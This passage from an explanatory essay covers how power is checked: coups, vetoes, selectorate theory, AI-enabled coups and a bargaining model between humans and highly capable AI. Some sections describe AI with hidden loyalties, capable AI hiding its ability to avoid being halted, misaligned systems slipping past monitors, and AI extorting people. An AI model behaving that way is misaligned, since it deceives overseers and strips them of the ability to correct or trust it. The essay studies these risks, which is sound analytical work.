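Seizing everything becomes dangerous when several members have soldiers. Ana, Ben and Cleo were safe together because none of them could overpower the other two. Egorov and Sonin cite research suggesting that many dictatorships rest on a similar balance between factions that cannot defeat one another, rather than on one person's unlimited rule. They also cite Svolik's estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Insiders with access to force can therefore remove a ruler, but the coup's leader often becomes the new ruler, and people outside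 the inner circle may gain nothing.

Dispersed force can make members less safe if striking first gives a large advantage. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that whichever of two rivals attacks first wins a prize 70% of the time, and that fighting costs each of them 15% of its value. Each then needs at least 55% of the prize to be content not to attack, so no division can satisfy both. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of a successful first strike may not be there to retaliate. Spreading weapons around protects members best when defending is easier than attacking.

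### Vetoes and the fear of what comes next

A veto lets a member block a change without fighting or leaving. A supermajority rule gives a large enough minority the same power, although in the group of 3, 4 and 5 the weakest member lost her place because the threshold was stricter.

Poland took the idea to an extreme. From the mid-17th century, a single deputy could break up a session of its parliament and cancel everything the session had passed. The rule was meant to prevent royal tyranny, and Polish kings did remain weak. But magnates and foreign governments could easily bribe a deputy, so the state could hardly reform its army or its taxes. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided up the whole country. Even without bribery, a veto gives a minority leverage. If nine members would each gain 10 from a reform and the tenth would lose 5, the tenth can block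 it to avoid her loss, or demand most of the others' combined gain of 90 in return for her consent.

In other cases a veto makes reform possible. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) gives the example of an absolute monarchy where both the rulers and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy. The rulers refuse the change because it would give the middle class the power to introduce full democracy, which the rulers like least. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate a similar choice facing Ana and a council.

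| Who decides | Ana's income per period | Each council member's income per period |
|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 5 | 2 |
| The council, with Ana keeping some privileges | 7 | 5 |
| The council, with no privileges for Ana | 3 | 8 |

Everyone prefers the second arrangement to the first. But if the council could abolish Ana's privileges one period later, she would get 7 once and 3 from then on, so she would accept only if she valued each period less than half as much as the one before. Giving her a veto over this change would solve the problem and leave everyone better off than under her sole rule, but the council members could then never get 8. Fear of the next step is not always harmful, since it also stopped Ben from helping to expel Cleo.

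Strong states may accept limits on their own power for related reasons. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry studied the settlements that followed the major wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. He argued that a victor has an interest in strategic restraint, which means giving up some freedom to exploit its power in return for weaker states' agreement to an order that should still serve the victor when its lead has shrunk. Institutions make this bargain more credible by giving weaker states a say and making it harder for the leader to go back on its word. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which joined a permanent alliance with Western Europe and helped set up common economic institutions.

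The record since then supports him only in part. NATO has lasted for more than seven decades, and the United States responded to France with restraint in 1966. But in 1971 the United States broke a central promise of the postwar monetary system, without consulting its allies, when it stopped exchanging other governments' dollars for gold. Critics such as Randall Schweller doubt that institutions can bind a dominant state when its important interests are at stake. Restraint that is voluntary at the start may last only while the leader still needs its allies, as happens in the derivation.

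### Enforcers, open books and short terms

An independent enforcer can punish a strong member whom nobody else dares to confront. But an enforcer strong enough to do so may also be strong enough to take over. From the 1190s, Genoa dealt with this problem by hiring a governor, the podestà, from another city, usually for a year at a time. He brought soldiers with him to keep the city's rival clans from fighting. In Greif's account, the podestà had enough force to tip the balance against any clan that attacked another, but not enough to rule without the clans. Auditors examined his conduct before he left. The system lasted more than a century, with interruptions. But the clans never disarmed, and Greif thinks the system gave them a reason to keep building up their strength.

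In experiments by Roman Sheremeta and his co-authors, participants often avoided conflict by accepting the outcome of a non-binding procedure. Groups that had paid to opt in were especially likely to accept it, perhaps because people who meant to comply were more willing to pay. But conflict was more common overall when participants had to pay to opt in than when opting in was free.

Transparency helps members notice a growing threat while they can still stop it. But it cannot solve the commitment problem. The two villages in the valley knew each other's strength perfectly and still fought. News that one member is gaining power quickly might even provoke an attack.

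Members need a source of information that the ruler does not control, because information he controls can be worse for them than none. Egorov and Sonin's survey illustrates this with a model of censorship. Suppose people would keep a capable ruler and remove an incapable one, and they think there is a 30% chance that theirs is capable. Without any news, they would remove him. He sets up a newspaper that always praises a capable ruler and praises an incapable one three times in seven. Half of the praise is then true, which is just enough to persuade readers to keep him, so he survives 60% of the time.

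Rotation of office limits how much power any leader can build up, but it also gives leaders less reason to care about what happens later. If the strong party, with δ at 0.9 and θ at 0.5, has only a 50% chance of still being in office next period and gets nothing after leaving, the largest share it will honour falls from 0.45 to 0.225. GPT-4o plundered the pool in its last round as king for much the same reason. An audit at the end of a term, like the one in Genoa, gives a departing leader something to lose.

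### Rules that last

Many communities that share a forest, fishery or canal combine several of these safeguards. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom drew eight design principles from long-lived examples. As listed in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, most people affected by the rules can help change them. Monitors are users themselves or answer at least partly to the users. Penalties start small and depend on the seriousness of the offence, and there is a cheap local way to settle disputes. Outside authorities leave users free to devise their own institutions. The remaining principles are clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions and, in larger systems, several layers of organisation.

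In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás examined 91 studies and found the principles well supported. This is good evidence about which institutions last, but weaker evidence about autonomy. A commons can survive for generations while a few families take most of the benefit, and the principles require only that most users have a say. It is also hard to tell how much of the cooperation the rules cause, since people who already trust one another will find it easier to adopt them.

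### When restraining the strong helps nobody

Limits on power can make an arrangement less efficient, even if everyone obeys them. Rubinstein and Yıldız (2021), in *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle*, add one rule to the jungle. To take something, an agent must be the best qualified of all who want it, by at least one standard the society accepts. If several agents qualify by different standards, the strongest gets it.

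One of their examples has four agents, who might be colleagues choosing offices. In this version the accepted standards are length of service and results.

| Colleague, strongest first | First choice | Second choice | Rank by service | Rank by results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Corner office | Garden office | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | Garden office | Corner office | 1 | 4 |
| Cleo | Corner office | Library | 4 | 1 |
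| Dan | Corner office | Attic | 2 | 3 |

In the original jungle, Ana would take the corner office, Ben the garden office, Cleo the library and Dan the attic. Under the new rule, Ana cannot justify taking the corner office, because Dan has served longer, Cleo has better results and both of them want it. Ben can justify it by his service, and he is stronger than Cleo, so he gets it. He would rather have the garden office, but Ana has better results and is stronger, so she keeps that one. Ana and Ben would both gain by swapping, and Cleo and Dan would lose nothing. But the swap would not last, because Ana would again hold an office she could not justify. Rubinstein and Yıldız show that this wasteful arrangement is the only equilibrium. Another of their examples has no equilibrium.

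The problem comes from a mismatch between strength and the accepted standards. Ana is stronger than Ben, but by each standard someone weaker than Ben outranks her. Without such a mismatch, the original jungle outcome survives the new rule and remains efficient. The outcome is also efficient when the only standard is a single strict ranking, and strength then no longer affects it. Ranking the four by service alone would give Ben the garden office, Dan the corner office, Ana her third choice and Cleo the remaining office, so Cleo might reasonably ask who chose service as the standard.

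## Could AI let a small group rule with few supporters?

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a strong party needing other people. Farmers at the head of a Nepali canal needed the labour of farmers at the tail, and even Stalin needed allies. Selectorate theory tries to explain how a ruler's policies depend on the number of people whose support she needs. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest set of those people whose support keeps her in office. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. In a one-party state, it may be the party's members, and the winning coalition may be a small group of powerful officials.

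### Buying support from ten people or a hundred

In an example from the same paper, a leader has $1,000 to spend. If she spends it all on a public good, such as reliable courts, everyone in the country gains $20. She could instead divide the money among her supporters as private rewards, such as bribes or government contracts.

| Supporters she needs | Private reward for each | Value of the public good to each |
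|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $20 |
| 50 | $20 | $20 |
| 100 | $10 | $20 |

In a country of 1,000 people, the courts are worth $20,000 in total. A leader who needs only ten supporters still does better by paying them privately, but one who needs a hundred has a selfish reason to provide the courts.

The size of the selectorate also affects how much supporters can demand. A challenger can promise them more than the leader gives them, but once in power he can replace them. In the model, a supporter's chance of a place in the challenger's later coalition is the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate.

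Suppose a leader has $100 a year to spend on each of the ten supporters she needs, and gives them only private rewards. Each supporter values next year's income half as much as this year's. A challenger offers each of them the full $100 this year, and would later pay his own supporters whatever the leader pays now. If the selectorate has 20 members, a supporter who switches has a 50% chance of being paid in later years, so the leader must pay each supporter about $67 a year to prevent switching. If it has 1,000 members, that chance is 1%, and about $50 is enough. Because the challenger can't commit to keeping those who switch, the leader can keep her supporters loyal for less than $100 each and take the rest herself.

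### How good is the evidence?

The same four political scientists reported in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) that larger winning coalitions went with better health, more literacy and faster growth, even after allowing for democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious flaw in the book's method. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes a good outcome, but the method credited everything they had in common to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed direction. The four had estimated that people lived almost 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest. Clarke and Stone judged that estimate more than four times too high.

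In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method but defended the theory. In new tests, coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced a measure that generally predicted government policy better than eight standard measures of regime type, even among non-democracies.

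The researchers who developed the theory ran those tests, and results from other studies are mixed. *Selectorate theory in hybrid regimes* compares Hong Kong with Singapore and finds that public goods increase with the size of the winning coalition. *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* finds little support for the basic theory in air pollution data, but more support for a version that also considers whether a state is capable and durable enough to provide clean air.

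The theory is least reliable for dictatorships, which matter most here. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* calls it a blunt instrument for understanding them, partly because it is hard to tell who belongs to the winning coalition when formal rules count for little. Rulers who relied on small coalitions have also governed very differently. South Korea's economy grew rapidly under military rule, while North Korea's rulers left their people poor. Rulers who need few supporters can more easily neglect everyone else, but some have had other reasons not to.

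### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Even a dictator with a tiny winning coalition has needed many other people to fight, collect taxes and keep the economy running. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews why past rulers shared power and finds that they often needed willing recruits for mass armies, taxes to pay for wars, and educated workers. Most European laws on universal suffrage, for example, came around major wars. Von Knebel considers fear of revolt less likely to be the main cause. If he is right, ordinary people gained political power largely because rulers needed them, and AI that can fight and work in their place would weaken their position.

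Deriving a safe share leads to the same conclusion. As AI replaces the work of a strong party's partners, that party can produce almost as much alone, so the largest promised share it will honour falls towards zero.

People who carry out orders can refuse them. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers to obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. If obedient AI systems replaced ten of the officers, that chance would rise to 35%, and if they replaced all 20, nobody would be left to refuse. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a plotter still has to worry about each of them.

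Large civilian projects involve the same difficulty. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone who needs a workforce that large has to convince many people that the project is at least acceptable. 80,000 Hours expects AI workforces to reduce this need.

### Three ways AI could help a coup

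Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. The researchers describe dynamics that could operate separately or together.

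Leaders might openly make AI systems loyal to themselves. A president could insist that military AI should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. If its designers train it to follow both the law and the president, but don't specify which takes priority, it might carry out an illegal order. The president could make this demand without planning a coup, and a threat of war might persuade others to accept it. He would not need to automate the whole army to stage a coup, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces didn't intervene.

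AI systems might also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for somebody else, such as an executive at the company that built them. This would be hardest to detect if AI did most of the company's development work, because few employees would be in a position to notice. Systems with a hidden loyalty could then help pass it on to the next generation. In 2025, Forethought described the deception that researchers had been able to train into AI as basic and easy to discover. How long that remains true depends partly on whether outside auditors have tools and access to match the developer's.

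The third dynamic is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Different groups could check one another if they all had equally good AI, but rising costs could reduce the number of companies building the most advanced systems, and a company that uses AI to speed up its research could pull further ahead. Access could also narrow inside the leading company. Once AI does the research, ordinary employees may no longer need the best models, while executives or officials may be able to demand unrestricted use. They could use the models to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into military systems.

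After the coup, the ruler could replace the people who helped him. Ben could make himself useful to Ana as a check on Cleo, but a ruler with obedient AI might not need anyone for that.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

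Suppose a government can spend 100 on schools and clinics that would raise workers' output by 400. If it taxes output at 30%, it gets back 120, so it gains 20 even if it cares nothing for the workers. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the same schools and clinics raise workers' output by only 100. The government gets back 30 and loses 70. It no longer has a financial reason to pay for them, though it still will if it cares about its citizens or fears the voters.

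Competition could speed up this process. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that does not, and the companies that win that business can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain rich while losing influence, or might eventually struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In some versions of this scenario, AI systems make the important decisions, so not even a small group of humans rules.

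In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil, which can give a government so much income that it has little reason to invest in its people. States and companies that earn their money from AI could also have little reason to invest in people. This outcome is not inevitable, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely and develop it in ways that make people more productive, so that people keep some bargaining power.

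Holding elections would not be enough to prove that voters still had power. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Qureshi suggested to Hadshar that people in a country like the United States would be outraged at losing political rights they had fought for. Hadshar replied that they might keep the vote. In her scenario, parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, who then compete to offer the most generous state payments. Voters get richer and have little reason to object, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This is only a scenario, and it requires the press, the courts and rival politicians all to miss or tolerate what is happening.

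### What a ruler would still need

A ruler with an AI army would still depend on whoever supplied it. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Some of these suppliers may be chokepoints, meaning nobody else can provide what they do. They could refuse to serve the ruler, and technicians could refuse to maintain the ruler's data centres.

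This is a good reason to doubt that anybody could soon rule alone. But selectorate theory suggests that a ruler who needs only a few suppliers and technicians would reward them and neglect everyone else. The threat to cut him off may also take time to work, since the chips he already has will keep running. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window* adds that AI depends on centralised and vulnerable infrastructure, so power could become more fragile as it becomes more concentrated. The paper predicts that powerful groups will race to strengthen their position before this weakness becomes critical.

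Rival groups would have AI too. Forethought considers a coup much more likely if one project is far ahead, though it still sees a serious risk with several equally capable companies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. But some ways of restraining one group strengthen another. Government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. Hadshar describes the reverse case, in which a company secretly keeps the ability to switch off its systems if a government abuses them. Audits that remove hidden loyalties would also remove this check on the government.

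AI might help citizens most by making it easier for them to organise. Ten million consumers who each lose 2 have little reason to fight a bad law, but an AI assistant that explained the law and coordinated a campaign at almost no cost could change that. Hadshar thinks such tools might make the majority more powerful than ever, although plotters could use them too. Organising is also less effective when people have little to withhold, because a ruler can ignore a strike by workers nobody needs.

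*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they would not be able to control autonomous agents and would have many redundant, disaffected citizens. The argument about agents has some force, since a ruler who can't trust his AI may hesitate to give it control of his army. The argument about citizens is weaker, because protesters have often brought down a government only after its soldiers stopped defending it, and a loyal AI army would keep defending it.

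### Training models to refuse

Developers could try to build AI systems that can refuse orders, as human soldiers can now. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a superintelligent system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Some developers have published relevant rules for their models.

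*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage from the document that compares Claude with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. In that passage, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks.

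The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains red-line principles against using OpenAI's models for severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance. These would rule out some methods a dictator might use. But OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that this would make the company a judge of morality at a very broad level. The concern is reasonable, since a model that refuses any order it considers illegitimate could also obstruct an elected government. Yet a model that leaves such judgements to its operators offers little protection if those operators are attempting a coup. OpenAI's new company principles also oppose concentrating power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

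Such rules have limits even if training works well. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models and acknowledges that it doesn't fully fit some specialised ones. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi notes that the company can still easily amend the document, though he thinks it is too early to make that difficult. An executive planning a coup might therefore change the rules first, or use a model without them. If every soldier runs on the same model, they will also probably all refuse an order or all obey it, whereas human officers might each decide differently. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several providers, which would restore some of that independence.

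A government may reject a supplier's limits. In early 2026, Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Stead and Hobbs see the dispute as a warning of how power concentration may develop.

### How extreme, and how likely?

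Researchers who warn about concentrated power have different outcomes in mind.

| Source | Who would hold power | What they would control |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | One person or a small group | A state, after a coup |
| 80,000 Hours | A small number of people | All the important decisions about the future |
| Stead and Hobbs | One actor or a small group | Enough to severely disempower most people, in an order nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse |
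| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly AI systems rather than people | Resources and outcomes that humans can no longer influence |

80,000 Hours says that a successful coup alone would not meet its definition, because no single government makes all the important decisions today. Stead and Hobbs require the new order to be entrenched, so even a brutal dictatorship would not count if it fell after ten years. An estimate of the chance of a coup is therefore not an estimate of the chance of permanent rule by a few people.

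Most published judgements describe the risk in words rather than numbers. Forethought calls the risk of extreme harm from AI-enabled coups "significant" if nobody acts, but believes countermeasures could make it very low. 80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power likely enough to be very concerning, but far from guaranteed. The two judgements are not independent, since Hadshar worked on both.

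In a 2023 survey reported by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. The two questions were similar, yet the answers were 69 years apart. The researchers could not account for progress since 2023, and we can't infer from their answers who would control the AI.

To estimate the risk of lasting rule by a few people, a forecaster would have to judge whether AI will replace enough soldiers and workers, whether a small group will control it, whether others will fail to stop that group, and whether its rule will last. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall risk is about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, the risk is about 41%.

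## Can humans keep a good bargain with far more capable AI?

AI systems might come to pursue their own goals, regardless of who owns them. Humans as a whole would then have to bargain with a far more capable party. Many people still expect the relationship to remain good for both sides, for one of three reasons.

The first is that AI will go on needing human work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs because the total amount of AI is limited. Suppose a certain amount of computing produces $1,000 of value when used for medicine or $2,000 when used for electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. The computing is better used for engineering, with the human seeing the patient. The human has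 a comparative advantage in medicine because a person who practices it gives up less value from other work than the AI would.

The second reason is human control over AI's goals, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects will keep AI subservient however intelligent it becomes. The third is law. The economist Robin Hanson argues that humans could live on income from their property if everyone, including AI, accepted the same laws. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also expect most people to prosper from investments and other income, even though automation would make wages collapse (*Life after work*).

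Mohseni uses a bargaining model to argue that none of these is enough in the long run unless the AI also cares about people.

### Dividing the world's resources

In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. Seven quantities describe their situation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ (capability) | How much the AI achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources |
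| θ (independence) | The fraction of its productivity the AI would keep without human work |
| α (alignment) | The weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1, with the rest on its own goal |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, from advantages such as patience and speed |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
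| s | How productive resources are in human hands, compared with 1 before AI |

Mohseni models human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources and s is how productive those resources are. Welfare rises more and more slowly as humans get richer. Before AI, humans had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so the no-interaction baseline is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. If AI makes resources s times as productive, humans need a share of 1/s to reach the same welfare, since sx is then 1 again.

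Now take an AI that doesn't care about humans (α = 0) and loses nothing from conflict (γ = 0). If it leaves humans a share x and they keep working for it, it produces κ(1 − x). If it keeps everything and works alone, it produces κθ. It therefore gains from a deal only if x is less than 1 − θ. Humans come out ahead only if x is more than 1/s. A share can satisfy both only if

θ < 1 − 1/s

This assumes that the minimum share needed to sustain human work is no larger than 1/s. If resources become twice as productive (s = 2), humans need half of them, and the AI can give up that much only if θ is below 0.5. If they become ten times as productive, humans need a tenth, and θ can be anything up to 0.9. Capability cancels out of the condition, so a highly capable AI can offer people a good deal if it depends on them, and a much weaker one may have no reason to if it can manage alone.

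The condition shows only that a good deal is possible. Suppose s is 10, human work requires a share of 0.05, and humans would lose half of their baseline welfare if talks failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them 0.05, which leaves them with a welfare of 0.39, down from 0.63. They would accept because refusing would leave them with 0.32. This can happen even if the AI depends on them completely. When Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of values, a mutually beneficial deal was possible without alignment in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

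Humans may also have leverage because they can do damage. If the AI would lose something in a conflict, it will accept any share up to 1 − θ + γ. With s at 10, humans facing a fully independent AI would have to threaten more than a tenth of its output. If humans can destroy 5 units, that is half of what the AI could produce at κ = 10 but only 0.5% at κ = 1,000, so a threat that worked early on would later be too small. Mohseni doesn't count a peace based on this threat alone as mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans weren't there.

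### How much would the AI have to care?

Once the AI is fully independent (θ = 1), each unit of resources it leaves to humans reduces its own output. Giving them the share x = 1/s costs it κx and provides them with their baseline welfare b, about 0.632. The AI gives its own output a weight of 1 − α and human welfare a weight of α, so it is willing to do this only if αb is at least (1 − α)κx. Rearranging gives a lower bound on alignment:

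α ≥ κx / (κx + b)

| | κ = 10 | κ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| s = 10 | 0.61 | 0.994 |

A larger share would not relax the bound, because human welfare rises more slowly than the AI's loss. The bound also holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it has to care more, and the first figure in the table rises from 0.89 to 0.93.

The numbers mean little by themselves because they depend on the units. If the AI's goal were to make paperclips, counting them in boxes of ten instead of one at a time would change κ tenfold. With s at 2, the bound for the same AI could be 0.89 or 0.99, depending on how the paperclips were counted. A score of 0.9 therefore couldn't show that a real system is safe. Mohseni's claim is that, in any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows.

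Even the trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that the value the AI gets from extra resources grows without limit relative to their value to humans. An AI that wanted only a fixed number of paperclips would not satisfy this premise. At high levels of independence, bargaining power and conflict costs to humans, Mohseni found that the median alignment required was 0.98 when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and 0.51 when it didn't.

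Growth could also weaken the premise. If human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, so that s always equalled κ, the bound would stay at 0.61. Humans would need an ever smaller share, and the AI would give up no more than before by leaving it to them. But people need some land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

### Who gets paid for being needed?

The discussion so far has treated humans as one party. Suppose instead that three teams of technicians can keep an AI's chips running equally well. The AI needs only one team, and the work is worth 100 to it. Each team earned 10 before AI and would now get 5 without a deal. If one team asks for 20, another can ask for 19, and the price keeps falling until it reaches 5. All three teams end up with less than they earned before AI, even though the AI cannot do without technicians. Ben and Cleo had the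 same problem when Ana needed only one of their votes.

Mohseni proves this result for two or more identical suppliers. A team without competitors would hold a chokepoint and could demand much more. The three teams could create a chokepoint by bargaining jointly, as long as none accepted a separate offer. Workers may also have to compete with machines. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that once AI can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the value of the computing needed to replace the workers.

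Mohseni also considers a case where 5% of the population controls something the AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline until θ reaches about 0.92, even with no alignment. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes the elite has more bargaining power and less to lose from conflict. With the same bargaining power and conflict losses, the majority would also need no alignment at θ = 0.5. Control of a chokepoint is one reason an elite might have these advantages, but the example doesn't measure how large they would be.

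Control of advanced chips and data centres could give humans leverage over AI for some time. Whoever controlled this hardware would hold that leverage, and everyone else would depend on how they used it.

### Proofs and assumptions

The condition on θ, the bound on α and the result about suppliers are proved from the model's definitions. Mohseni assumes, however, that AI will become independent of humans. He also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will lose relatively less from conflict, humans will lose more, and the AI will gain bargaining power. He acknowledges that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case AI might continue to depend on them.

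During the transition, humans who can still halt AI development may do so because they expect worse terms later, even when both sides could gain by continuing. A moderately caring AI can make this commitment problem worse because it offers better terms at the start, which gives humans more to lose by going on. In one example, wasteful halts occur in 65% of the possible later situations if α is zero and in 86% if it is 0.8. They disappear once α is slightly above 0.995.

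If humans halt any AI known to be highly capable, and hiding ability takes little effort and usually succeeds, then every capable AI has a reason to hide its ability, including an aligned one that values continuing to run. Humans then learn little from testing, and they can't treat concealment as proof of bad intentions.

Alignment may also fail to last. Suppose aligned AI systems leave 10% of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything and use it to spread. If monitors catch 15% of the misaligned systems and take half of what they have, the average penalty is only 7.5%, so misaligned systems still grow faster and eventually take over. To prevent this, the penalty would have to average at least 10%. This assumes that systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, which may not be true while developers decide which models to copy or retire.

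### Does comparative advantage protect people?

Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage could keep human work useful, but the work must also add enough to cover what people need in return. If people add 3% to the AI's output but need 10% of all resources to match their old standard of living, the AI loses by paying them that much.

Smith has an answer to this that the model can't represent, because it includes only one kind of resource. AI needs chips and people don't, so if chips are what limits AI, it may lose almost nothing by leaving farmland to humans. Smith points out that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, which suggests that turning energy into computing will remain hard.

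Energy is the exception, as Smith says. If more energy could easily become more computing, it might be profitable to starve people to run more AI. He compares this to what happened to horses, which could still pull things well when motor vehicles arrived but used land and human effort that had become more valuable elsewhere. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he wrote that readers could take it as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres use. Such limits could work, but people would need enough political power to enforce them after their work had lost much of its value.

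Matthew Barnett guessed in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (January 2025) that there was roughly a one in three chance of wages falling that far within 20 years. He added that even then, people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. But these sources of income would depend on owners and governments continuing to honour claims that workers could no longer back up by withholding their labour.

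### Would a powerful AI bother to harm anyone?

Barnett argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (December 2024) that humans should consider giving AI systems legal rights. In the discussion that followed, he suggested that as humans lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less worthwhile. Hunter-gatherers today, for example, rarely get in the way of anyone's plans, so few people have a reason to fight them.

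The researcher Steven Byrnes raised the possibility that AI systems could extort people by demanding more and more in return for not attacking. Barnett replied that even this would probably not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because the economy is positive-sum. But a growing total doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. When Mara and Tom's harvest rose from 20 sacks to 30, Mara still ended up with less than she had alone. Barnett may turn out to be right about the outcome, but that depends on how the gains are divided.

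Mohseni agrees with Barnett that if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans, δ is zero and humans keep their baseline even when bargaining fails. But an AI could make δ positive without violence, by outbidding people for land and energy. Besides what they consume, people may value the ability to correct the AI. In that case, even an AI with limited goals needs some alignment, because it has to care enough to accept correction.

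### Contracts and property for AI

Legal rights for AI might make peace more profitable than conflict. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Courts could then enforce many small deals, such as a medical discovery in exchange for computing time, but not a treaty in which humans and AI promised not to destroy each other, because a destroyed side could not sue.

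In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gains 5,000 and ends the game, while each completed trade earns both sides 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than it could have by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed. But if each trade were worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 300 to each side. Trading is worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. AI systems might trade often enough for this to be realistic, but nobody knows the real figures.

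Fear could also prevent cooperation in Salib and Goldstein's game. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000, but a side that tries to trade with an attacker gets nothing, so a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. They suggest that granting AIs rights could help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

They don't expect rights to restrain every AI. Trade gives an AI no reason to keep the peace if it can defeat humans while losing almost nothing and has no use for their work. But they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, because the more valuable its time becomes, the more it gains by leaving lesser tasks to people. So they and Mohseni differ mainly on how long human work will remain worth paying for.

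Rights could also bring that point closer, since an AI could spend its earnings on becoming more powerful, so Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to improve or copy themselves freely. They add that an AI with property can be fined, whereas one that already expects humans to shut it down has little to lose by breaking the law.

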